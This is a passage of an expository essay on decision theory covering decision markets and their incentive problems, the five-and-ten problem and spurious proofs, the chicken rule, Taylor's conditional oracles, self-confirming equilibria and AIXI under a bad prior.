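Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. Suppose some set of final forecasts would make the company certain to reject wind. Then two traders who agree about solar but disagree about wind would expect the same payment for any given report that leads to those forecasts, because the company will never observe a result for wind. The same report is therefore best for both traders, even though their disagreement means it can't be honest for both. With a single expert instead of a market, the company can sometimes rule out an option and still strictly reward honesty, but only for exceptional forecasts. Arbitrarily close to each of these, there must be another forecast for which the company might still choose any option.

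A small chance doesn't restore the incentive by itself, because a forecaster would still care mostly about the likely options. The company also has to divide each score by the probability with which it chose that option:

payment = score / probability of choosing the option.

Each option's probability then cancels out of the expected payment, which equals the sum of the expected scores for all the options. A trader therefore expects to earn as much as if the company had tried every option. The multiplier is the importance weight used in off-policy evaluation, with each option counting in full.

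Suppose the company takes the better-looking option with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. The honest trader's correction to the solar forecast counts only one time in 100, but it pays 100 times as much, so its expected reward is still 2/9. Lying about wind no longer increases the expected reward for correcting solar. It adds an expected loss of 0.32, because the company will invest in wind one time in 100 and multiply the trader's loss by 100. A trader who lies about wind expects to lose about 0.10 overall.

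Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't grade. If the assistant might grade any question, and divides the chosen question's score by the chance of choosing it, the expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded them all. Students and traders don't need to know the chances, as long as they trust that every question or option has some chance of being chosen.

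*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the scheme to ordinary trading. A security pays 1/φ dollars if the company takes a particular option and a particular outcome follows, where φ is the probability of taking that option. Buyers pay in advance and get no refund, so they can't owe more later. At φ = 0.001, a security on an outcome with a 40% chance is worth 40 cents, but it pays $1,000 four times in 10,000 and otherwise nothing. Its standard deviation is $20, compared with 49 cents for an ordinary $1 bet on the same outcome.

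A smaller φ therefore means fewer bad choices but more erratic payments, and it exposes the company to larger losses when an unlikely option comes up. If the mountain road is 15 minutes slower, taking it with a probability of 0.001 adds about a second per trip on average. The same probability of a merger that would destroy $10 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. Traders might also doubt that the company would go through with such a merger, which would leave them little reason to forecast its results carefully.

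An organization with many similar questions can reduce how much money traders tie up. It could open 1,000 markets and announce that it will pick one at random, run an experiment to settle it and cancel the rest. Traders could use the same money in all 1,000 markets. The organization can still use the other 999 forecasts, but doing so creates a new opportunity for manipulation if payments stay at their ordinary size.

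For example, suppose two contractors want a government contract. With probability 0.01, officials award it at random and settle the market. In the other 99% of cases, they cancel all trades and follow the market's ranking 80% of the time. A contractor who trades to rank first therefore wins the contract through the ranking 79.2% of the time and risks a trading loss only 0.5% of the time. It could stake up to 158 times the contract's value and still break even on average. Dividing payments by 0.005 would multiply trading losses by 200 and remove this advantage, but honest traders would need much more money to cover their possible losses.

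### The two coins

Refunds can distort prices even if nobody wants to influence the decision. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight illustrated this with two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A contract on either coin pays $1 if the coin lands heads. When the market closes, the organizer flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds all trades on the other one.

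A decision-maker who wants heads should prefer A, but a trader may prefer a contract on B because refunds remove many of the cases in which it would lose. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organizer won't flip it and the trader will get a refund.

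How much the refund matters depends on r, the chance that traders learn B's type before the market closes. If the organizer flips B unless they learn that it always lands tails, then the contract's fair price is

price of B = 0.59 / [0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − r)].

This is 74 cents at r = 0.5 and a dollar at r = 1, and it exceeds A's 60 cents once r is above about 4%. At smaller positive values of r, traders have a reason to bid B up to about 60 cents but no higher, because a higher price would make the organizer flip B even without any news.

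Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this for a market that refunds everyone whenever its price closes below some cutoff. Two traders might both think the market has a 50% chance of closing above the cutoff, and that the coin would land heads 70% of the time if it does. If the market closes below the cutoff, one thinks the chance of heads is 10% and the other thinks it is 30%. Their overall probabilities of heads are 40% and 50%, but they expect the same return under any payout rule, so they make the same bid. At least one of those bids doesn't reflect the trader's overall belief.

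The argument closely resembles the full-support proof because in both, a forecaster's belief about an untested possibility can't affect the payment. The theorem is about whether prices match beliefs, so it doesn't show that a market comparing several options will always choose the wrong one.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up a real market on the two coins and arranged to reveal B's type 24 hours before the close. The formula gives a price of 100% for this setup, but traders quickly pushed B to only about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user created more markets to correct the gap, but it remained. A price of 90% would be fair if traders thought there was about a 14% chance that the organizer would flip the lower-priced coin, although they may just have thought the small gain wasn't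 worth tying up their money.

The experiment confirmed the prediction about prices, but the distortion disappeared by the close, after everyone had learned B's type. The procedure also leads to good choices. Flipping B if it always lands heads, and A otherwise, gives heads 83.6% of the time, far more often than committing to A from the start.

Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the problem can last until the decision. Each day, the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals B's type, and any other number does nothing. The market is equally likely to close before or after the revelation, so r is 0.5 and B should trade at about 74 cents. Half the time, the organizer will flip B without knowing its type, even though A is the better choice. The loss here is only one percentage point. But if A landed heads 73% of the time, traders would still price B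 above A, and the loss would be 14 points.

The newsletter calls the original setup an edge case. The setup requires known odds, a scheduled revelation before the decision and a market that fully controls the choice. The newsletter describes a rock paper scissors match in which Manifold's traders chose each move through a decision market and beat a single opponent 4–3. It doesn't treat the win as meaningful evidence, and a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

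### When prices can guide a decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both coin examples. The bias arises only when the decision-maker chooses using information that arrived after traders set the price. Hanson had discussed this "decision selection bias" in a 1999 talk and in papers published in 2006. He argues that organizations can usually avoid it by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the time of a decision just before making it, so that nothing important happens between the last trade and the choice.

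Hanson suggests that, when the right time to decide is uncertain, the organizer should open a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the version with daily draws, traders would then value B at 59 cents and A at 60. If waiting were free and B's type were sure to become known eventually, they would value waiting at almost 84 cents, so the organizer would correctly wait.

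Hanson also notes that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the bias. But adding a little randomness while keeping ordinary refunds hardly helps. If the organizer of Bailey's market had flipped the lower-priced coin 5% of the time, B's fair price before the revelation would have fallen only from $1 to 96 cents. Dividing each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the flip would have brought the price down to 59 cents, because the rare flips of an always-tails coin would then have counted in full. Cancelling every trade except those on randomly chosen flips would also have brought it down to 59 cents.

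Some defenders of decision markets argue that only the prices of unlikely options are distorted. Suppose a coin probably lands heads 40% of the time, and the organizer will flip it only if its price closes above 50 cents. Paying 45 cents can be sensible, because if others push the price above 50, they have probably learned that the coin is more likely to land heads than it seemed. But a trader whose own trade moves the price from 49 to 51 cents has learned nothing about the coin. That trader is probably paying 51 cents for a 40% chance of a dollar, and should sell.

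On this view, a market can pick the best option even though its prices for the others are too high. For example, an unusual cancer treatment might suit only the 1% of patients with a certain scan result. Bets on the treatment could still trade at a high price before the scan, because buyers get their money back whenever doctors reject the treatment. That price would be a poor estimate of the treatment's effect on an average patient.

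The argument is sound if the decision immediately follows the last trade. Dynomight's version with daily draws shows how it can fail otherwise. Buyers there have a reason to push the worse coin into first place, because they will sometimes get a refund if bad news arrives in time. Dynomight also objected that a trader can be sure of bidding honestly only when no one else will trade afterwards. If everyone waits for that moment, the market has little time to combine what its traders know.

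### Unlikely policies as signs of an unusual world

An unlikely decision can also reveal what the decision-maker knows or wants. Suppose forecasters estimate the risk of nuclear war if a US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider both the danger of direct combat with Russia and what else a president willing to give that order might do. Their answer could be a good conditional prediction and still overstate the danger added by the no-fly zone, just as the average mountain trip reflected the storms in which drivers took that road.

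Putting traders in charge removes the president's private motives, but critics of futarchy argue that traders can create a similar problem. Suppose national welfare is equally likely to be 100 in good times or 60 in bad times, and building a proposed huge bronze bull would lower it by 1. If traders expect the market to approve the statue regardless of the economy, contracts conditional on approval should trade at 79. But if they also believe the market would reject it only after bad news about the economy, contracts conditional on rejection might trade at 60. Because 79 is higher than 60, the market approves a harmful project, and the belief about rejection is never tested.

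This resembles the cosmic ray problem, in which an agent avoided the $100 because it thought only a fault could lead it to take the money. A wealthy trader could break the pattern by buying the rejection contracts until their price exceeded 79. The market would then reject the statue, and the contracts would be worth 80 on average. But the trader would need to be confident that the low price doesn't reflect someone else's knowledge of a coming recession. The pattern is therefore most likely to last when information is scattered among many people, which is when a market would otherwise be most useful.

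There is little evidence from real forecasters. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like various car features if market researchers tested them. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that contracts trading at high prices were priced about right, while those trading at low and medium prices were priced far too high. Employees may have reasoned that managers would test an odd feature only if they knew something good about it. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers, and it may have cancelled the trades on them instead of settling them at zero, which could explain much of the apparent optimism.

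### Avoiding random choice

A company that only wants to know what to do can ask a single expert for a recommendation and offer the expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the company to choose well, and the company can always follow the advice. Chen and colleagues show that a payment rule of this general kind exists if, roughly, the decision-maker never prefers a lottery between two options to the better of the two. Anyone who maximizes expected value meets this condition, but someone who would rather toss a coin between two equally needy patients than pick one does not.

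With a suitable rule, the expert also has a strict incentive to forecast the recommended option accurately. The company still learns little about the other options, and it can't tell how much it would lose if the recommended one became unavailable. The method assumes that the expert has no other stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine recommendations from several experts, who may know different things.

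Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, instead score forecasts against something the company can observe whichever option it takes. In their main version, the company has a private signal about one of the options, such as the result of a small internal test. Experts who have their own signals forecast the company's signal. The company scores their forecasts against its signal, then chooses the option that looks best given all the information.

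In their simulations, a signal is positive with probability 2/3 if an option would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. Suppose success and failure are equally likely beforehand, and an expert has a positive signal. The expert should put the chance of success at 2/3 and the chance that the company's signal is also positive at

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

The company can work backwards from a forecast of 5/9 to the expert's 2/3. If its own signal is also positive, the chance of success rises to 80%. The expert's payment doesn't depend on the choice, so the expert gains nothing by lying to influence it. Wang and Pfeiffer report that artificial agents trained with this mechanism performed about as well as a Bayesian model with access to all the signals.

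Using a proxy weakens the incentive. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports 5/9 instead of 1/2 gains 0.006 on average, but would gain 0.056 by using the same information to forecast success itself. The company could offset this by multiplying payments by nine, far less than the factor of 1,000 needed for an option chosen one time in a thousand.

The method relies on signals that are independent once the true outcome is known. If the company's test and the experts' information share the same flaw, the experts earn more by predicting the flawed result than by predicting the option's true outcome. This limitation is serious for untried options, because there are no past results to check the signals against. The experts also must not know in advance which option the company's signal is about, or they would have no reason to be careful about the others.

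A company without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of its profit and takes no part in the forecasting. Or it can ask two people for their signals and reward them for agreeing, while using their answers on similar past tasks to penalize automatic agreement. Both methods fail if the adviser or the two people collude with the forecasters.

Rubi Hudson has proposed making two predictors compete. Each forecasts every option, and its reward is its own score minus its rival's on the option the company takes. If the rival is honest and both have the same beliefs, a predictor can't expect a reward above zero whichever option the company takes, so it gains nothing by steering the choice.

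Competition can also expose a lie. Suppose the company takes the option with the highest forecast from either predictor. Both know that the chance of a profit is 2/5 for wind and 1/3 for solar. If one claims that wind has no chance, the other can report 2/5. The company then invests in wind, and the liar loses 0.32 on average. If both lie about wind, either one can gain by switching to the truth. Under this rule, the company chooses the best option in any stable outcome, without choosing at random.

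The assumption of shared beliefs is essential. Suppose one predictor believes solar has a 2/3 chance, while the other knows it has only 1/3. The company invests in solar because of the mistaken forecast, and the better-informed predictor earns an expected 2/9 from the bad choice. Competition is therefore better suited to two copies of one AI model with the same information than to human experts whose knowledge differs.

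## Actions the agent is certain it will not take

The ratio formula gives no prediction for an action the agent is certain it won't take, but the agent still needs one to compare its options.

### The five-and-ten problem

Researchers study this with a deliberately trivial choice, the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which is deterministic. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own program should also know what it will do, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

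Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent fills this gap by predicting that taking the $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5, which confirms its prediction about its own behavior. Because it never takes the $10, it never finds out that its prediction about the $10 was wrong.

The agent can just as consistently be certain that it will take the $10. Its prediction for taking the $5 is then undefined, and it takes the $10 as long as it replaces that prediction with any value below $10. A person who always takes the larger bill might think, "I'd only take the $5 if I had gone blind." That prediction is absurd but harmless, because the person still makes the right choice.

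In the cosmic ray problem, the unlikely action had a small positive probability, so the agent's conditional prediction was well defined and accurate. An action the agent is certain it will not take has probability zero, so a prediction conditional on it is undefined. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018), who had earlier argued for evidential decision theory (EDT), counts this kind of conditioning as an important argument for causal decision theory (CDT).

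Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because nobody can fully explain how an agent should predict the results of its options, even when it knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. Their reason is not that they expect future machines to get stuck by working out their own actions.

### How a false-looking proof makes itself true

The same failure occurs in agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $5 if it can prove "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y" for some x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though each bill pays its face value.

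The explanation depends on two facts about logic. An "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. And according to Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument then runs as follows:

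- Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof that favors the $5, so it will take the $5.
- It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true automatically.
- Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself.
- By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
- The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

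The proof contains no logical mistake. P is true of an agent that takes the $5, but it doesn't describe what the agent would have received by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a long search allows the agent to find the proof.

This agent takes the $10 only by default, which may seem to rig the result. An agent that started with the shortest proofs and acted on the first payoffs it established would do better here, because the correct proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an essay by Vladimir Slepnev, shows that this isn't a reliable solution. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its program chose a given policy.)

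Slepnev's agent accepts any valid proof that an action is best, and a badly designed search program gives it a spurious one. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The correct proof must then work through that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay about as short as before. If the calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice for the wrong reason.

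A little uncertainty doesn't remove the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously within that 95%. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in agents that use a simulated betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can prove them. A trader in this market can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the bet leads the agent to avoid the action, the trader loses no money and can make the same bet again. Traders in decision markets likewise lose nothing on a false forecast when their bets are cancelled.

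### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before evaluating its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action.

If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent will never find a proof that it won't take an action, because it would then take that action and make the conclusion false. The rule also blocks spurious proofs about payoffs. The system can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 yields $0, the contradiction would let it prove that the agent won't take the $10. The rule makes that proof impossible, so the agent compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10.

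Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines an agent that can look up whether any statement is provable. For each action, it tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it tests $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to keep both of those payoffs and take the $5. The statement that it won't take the $10 would therefore be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

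The agent can avoid this by testing the highest possible payoff first for every action. A proof that it won't take an action would then make that action look as good as possible, and the agent would contradict one of its own proofs. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this kind of agent, no other search order guarantees the best available payoff.

The guarantee applies only when the agent evaluates its own options. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent advising a program that always picks the lowest of three payoffs. Because the program provably never picks the middle one, one can prove that if it picks the middle one, it gets the highest payoff. The agent may then recommend the middle option instead of the one with the highest payoff.

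Benson-Tilsen also finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge. An agent able to edit its own program might not keep the rule.

The chicken rule can also distort predictions. Suppose taking the $10 bill brings a $100 fine if the agent's proof system can prove that the agent won't take it, and otherwise pays as usual. No such proof exists, so the agent could take the bill without being fined. But the proof system can't prove its own consistency, and another argument using Löb's theorem shows that the agent would take the $10 only if the chicken rule forced it to. Within the proof system, taking the $10 therefore implies the fine, so the agent takes the $5.

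The proof-based rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In a probabilistic version, the agent would take any action that has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the agent otherwise prefers the $5. If taking the $10 has probability zero, the agent takes it, so the probability should have been 1. If the probability is positive, the agent takes the $5, so the probability should have been zero. The discussion of Jessica Taylor's essay *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* compares this to the liar's paradox. The proof-based rule avoids the paradox only because a proof system leaves some truths unproved.

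### Overruling the program

CDT never divides by zero, because it treats the action as an intervention instead of conditioning on it. A CDT agent therefore predicts that taking the $10 bill will yield $10, no matter what it expects to do.

Taylor describes another advantage of CDT in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. To find the probability of its own action, an EDT agent has to model a world that contains its own program, which is modeling a world that contains the program, and so on forever. A CDT agent can ignore the copy of its program in each imagined world, because the intervention overrides the copy's decision. This works at least when nobody else is predicting the agent.

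However, if the agent's program outputs "take the $10", then in an imagined world where the agent takes the $5, the machine ran the program and did something else. *Functional Decision Theory* calls these "impossible interventions". A law of physics has failed in such a world, and that could affect more than the choice of bill.

Suppose we replace the $10 bill with a ticket that pays $10 only if the laws of physics never fail. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 could imagine taking the ticket only in a world where a law has failed, so it would expect the ticket to pay nothing and would take the $5. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* argues that CDT can bet sensibly on the laws if facts about the actual world settle some claims about what would have happened. If the laws actually hold, the agent could then expect the ticket to pay.

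The problem arises differently for Kment's combination of EDT and CDT, which evaluates each option assuming that the facts beyond the agent's influence allow the agent to take it. If the agent is certain that those facts rule out taking the $10, it would again be conditioning on something with probability zero.

Functional decision theory instead changes the program's output, so the outputs of any copies change too. But the agent must then reason from a false mathematical statement, such as "this program outputs $10" when it outputs $5. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail in such a case and how the failure would affect other programs. They aren't sure that a satisfactory general answer exists.

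The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent that takes the $10", which is true of some possible agents. But to do this, the agent must set aside its knowledge of which program it is running.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi offered a more radical solution, arguing that agents have no probabilities for their own options while deciding between them. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent can't be certain that it will take the $5 while it is still choosing.

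One argument for the thesis is that bets can't measure an agent's probabilities for its own actions. Philosophers often measure people's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $100 if it takes the $5 bill. The agent should be willing to pay up to $95, because it can then take the $5 and collect the $100. This is true even if it had been about to take the $10, so the price doesn't measure how likely it thought it was to take the $5. Levi also argued that someone who is certain they won't do something no longer regards it as an option, so they have no reason to evaluate it.

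Critics, including the philosopher Alan Hájek, reject the thesis. The bet gives the agent a new reason to take the $5, which shows that bets are a poor way to measure this kind of probability, not that the probability doesn't exist. People often have a good idea of what they will choose before they finish deliberating. It would also be odd if an onlooker could predict the agent's choice from its program but the agent, with the same information, could not.

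For a computer program, the thesis works better as a design rule than as a description. Ordinary planners follow it, but agents with a self-model don't. Even without a self-model, an agent that knows its own program has enough information to work out what it will choose.

A comment on the essay *An environment for studying counterfactuals* suggests, as a compromise, that a good decision theory should need only the uncertainty an agent naturally has about its choice while it is still thinking and might discover a good argument for any option. The essay itself shows how easily an agent can lose its uncertainty. Its agent starts with a positive probability for every action because it might act at random. If it then observes that it won't act at random this time, some of those probabilities fall to zero.

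### Conditional probability without the ratio

Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed theories in which conditional probabilities are basic and don't need to come from a ratio.

There are also good reasons outside decision theory to want probabilities conditional on events that have probability zero. Suppose someone picks a point on a globe at random. The equator has no area, so the chance of landing exactly on it is zero. But if the point is on the equator, the chance that it is in the Western Hemisphere clearly seems to be one half.

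In these theories, the ratio formula survives as a multiplication rule:

P(outcome and action) = P(outcome | action) × P(action).

When the action has probability zero, the rule becomes 0 = x × 0, which is true for every x. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can therefore have a well-defined and correct prediction for the $10. But the rule also permits predicting that the $10 will yield nothing, so the agent needs some other basis for choosing the correct prediction.

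Popper's theory helps even less if taking the $10 is a logical contradiction, as it is for an agent that treats its program's output as a truth of logic. The theory assigns every statement a probability of 1 given a contradiction, so the agent would be certain that taking the $10 yields $10 and also certain that it yields nothing.

In 1994, the philosopher Vann McGee showed that Popper's conditional probabilities are equivalent to ratios of infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. An agent could assign an infinitesimal probability to taking the $10 bill, then calculate conditional probabilities by dividing as usual. It would still need a way to decide how much of that infinitesimal probability to assign to worlds where it takes the bill and gets $10.

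### Taylor's conditional oracles

Taylor's essay gives one answer. It starts by observing that the belief that keeps an EDT agent taking the $5 is extremely unstable. If the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability ε, then

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = ε/ε = 1,

however small ε is. The prediction can be wrong only when ε is exactly zero.

To use this, Taylor imagines a conditional oracle, a device that compares two conditional probabilities. The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5, where "winning" means getting $10. It then takes the bill that the oracle favors. The oracle can answer at random, but its answers must be accurate about a world that includes both the agent and the oracle itself. It must favor the $10 if

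P(win and take $10) × P(take $5) > P(win and take $5) × P(take $10),

and the $5 if the inequality is reversed. This is a comparison of two ratios, rearranged to avoid division. If the oracle always favors the $5, the agent never takes the $10, and both sides are zero. Any answer then counts as accurate, including the one that keeps the agent taking the $5.

Taylor therefore adds a stricter condition. The oracle's answers must also be the limit of answers that are accurate about slightly different worlds, in which the oracle gives every possible answer with some positive probability. This rules out the bad case:

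- In each of these worlds, the oracle sometimes favors the $10, so the agent takes it with some probability ε greater than zero.
- The left side of the inequality is ε × (1 − ε), and the right side is zero, because taking the $5 never wins.
- An accurate answer about this world must therefore favor the $10.
- The same is true however small ε becomes, so the limit also favors the $10.

An agent using such an oracle always takes the $10. Taylor proves that an oracle meeting the condition exists for any finite set of programs that always halt. The small probabilities appear only in the definition of the oracle, so the agent never has to take the $5, whereas an agent that explores sometimes takes actions that look worse. However, the oracle is a mathematical idealization that no one could run as a program.

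Taylor compares the method to trembling-hand equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. Suppose two players each press A or B, and both receive $10 if they both press A but nothing otherwise. Both pressing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if each player thinks the other has a tiny chance of pressing A by mistake, A becomes the better choice. Selten's test keeps an equilibrium only if each player's choice is still best under some pattern of tiny mistakes, so it eliminates the one where both press B.

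Selten's players consider each other's mistakes, which happen independently, whereas Taylor's agent conditions on its own mistake. When several of Taylor's agents share an oracle, their mistakes can be correlated.

This affects which outcomes are possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so only mutual defection passes Selten's test. With a shared oracle, mutual cooperation is also possible. If the imagined mistakes nearly always happen together, a player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too, and so prefers to cooperate and get 2 rather than defect and get 1.

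### Which mistakes the agent imagines

A limit guarantees that the agent has a prediction for every action, but the prediction depends on how the agent imagines the action coming about. This can change the agent's choice in the cosmic ray problem, but not in the five-and-ten problem, where the $10 bill is worth $10 however the agent came to take it.

There, the $100 was worth 100 − 1,000q, where q was the probability of a cosmic ray given that the agent took it. Suppose the agent takes the $100 by an ordinary mistake with probability ε and because of a ray with probability δ. Then q = δ/(δ + ε). Both probabilities can shrink to zero in several ways:

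| How they shrink | q approaches | Value of the $100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Rays become rare much faster (δ = ε²) | 0 | $100 |
| Both shrink together (δ = ε) | ½ | −$400 |
| Ordinary mistakes become rare much faster (ε = δ²) | 1 | −$900 |

In every row, the agent ends up certain that it won't take the $100. As Demski and Garrabrant warn, adding uncertainty so that a prediction is defined doesn't ensure that the prediction is reasonable.

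Other agents' behavior causes a similar problem. Their mistakes, though rare overall, may be common in the imagined worlds where the agent takes an unusual action, because the limit does not require the others to behave sensibly there.

Taylor found that this can make even a single agent choose badly when it decides in stages. The oracle compares only two options at a time, so an agent with three options needs two programs. For example, the first program might either take nothing or pass control to the second, which takes the $5 or the $10. Taylor found a counterexample after initially thinking that the limits would make the agent choose the best option.

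Suppose that in the imagined worlds, the second program chooses the $10 with a small probability ε, and in 90% of those cases the first program takes nothing. Choosing the $10 then has an expected value of only

0.1 × $10 = $1,

compared with about $5 for choosing the $5. The second program therefore chooses the $5. The first program passes control, because $5 is better than nothing. As ε shrinks to zero, so does the probability that the first program takes nothing, but the 90% stays the same. The agent ends up with the $5 because of a threat that has no chance of being carried out.

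An oracle that could compare all three options at once might fix this example. But Taylor considers the problem serious for any sequence of decisions, and for groups of agents that share a goal, because each decision can still depend on what the other decisions would be in a case that never happens.

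## Wrong predictions that prevent their own correction

An agent that underrates an action avoids it, so it never sees the results that would raise its estimate, and the error can last forever. Overestimates tend to disappear with experience, because the agent takes the action, sees the disappointing result and lowers its estimate.

Suppose an agent's usual action gives a reward of 5 per round, and another action gives 10 but the agent believes it gives 2. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, never tries the other action. Over 10,000 rounds it collects 50,000 instead of 100,000, and it still believes the other action gives 2. If it had instead believed that an action giving 2 gave 10, it would have tried that action and corrected the mistake within a few rounds.

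Bad luck can have the same effect as a false belief. Suppose the other action gives a reward of 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 10. A greedy agent tries it once, then continues for as long as its average reward from the action is at least 5. Half of these agents get nothing on the first try and never return. Others give up after a later run of bad luck, so about 54% in total abandon the better action for good. The rest keep taking it and learn its true value.

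### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes players who each do the best they can given their beliefs. Their beliefs about what actually happens are correct, but their beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently may be false. No player ever sees anything that contradicts these beliefs. Battigalli independently introduced the idea in 1987, as Formenti (2026) notes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*.

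For example, a shop owner earns 5 in her own town and could earn 10 by opening a branch in the next town. She doesn't open it because she believes the shop already there would start a price war, leaving her with 2. In fact, the other shop would accept the competition. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, which requires each player's choice to be best against what the others would actually do.

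Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, develop a stricter version of this equilibrium in which players also use what they know about one another's payoffs. If the first shop knew that a price war would cost its rival more than sharing the market, it could work out that the threat was empty.

Better feedback also helps. The shop might see its rival accept a newcomer and correct its belief without taking any risk. In Formenti's version of the theory, where players suspect that their own models are wrong, more informative feedback can shrink the set of action combinations that persist in this way but never enlarge it. Formenti also finds that more cautious players don't always get stuck more often, even though a familiar action looks safer than an untried one. They do under extra assumptions, including that players observe their own payoffs.

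Repetition alone does not guarantee that wrong predictions are corrected. According to *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018), if players adapt to what they observe and their behavior converges, it must converge to a self-confirming equilibrium, which is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium.

### A Bayesian agent held in place by its prior

Even an agent that considers every computable environment can get stuck with a poor policy. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives each of these environments a positive prior probability, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI keep following any computable policy, even a poor one, as long as the policy's expected reward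 stays above a small threshold ε.

They start with an ordinary prior and add an extra environment, which can be called "hell". Hell behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays nothing forever once the agent deviates. The new prior favors hell over the ordinary prior by 1 to ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the proof is short:

- While the agent follows the policy, hell and the ordinary prior predict the same observations. Nothing the agent sees can change the odds, so the probability of hell stays at 1/(1 + ε).
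- Deviating pays nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
- The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. It will stick to a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward, even if another policy would earn nearly all of it.

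A bad prior does much less harm to a system that only predicts than to one that also chooses actions. When a system that only predicts is given a computable sequence of symbols, changing the computer language that defines its prior adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the system sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI also learns to predict accurately, but only for the actions it takes.

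This proof deliberately uses a perverse prior. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that imaginary dangers are unlikely to cause much trouble in practice. A theory with a physical law that applies to only one action is more complex, so it has a lower prior probability. Most real dangers can also be detected without taking the dangerous action. For instance, smaller tests can show that firing a nuclear arsenal would be dangerous. A false fear lasts only if trying the action is the only way to disprove it.

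### Exploration and its price

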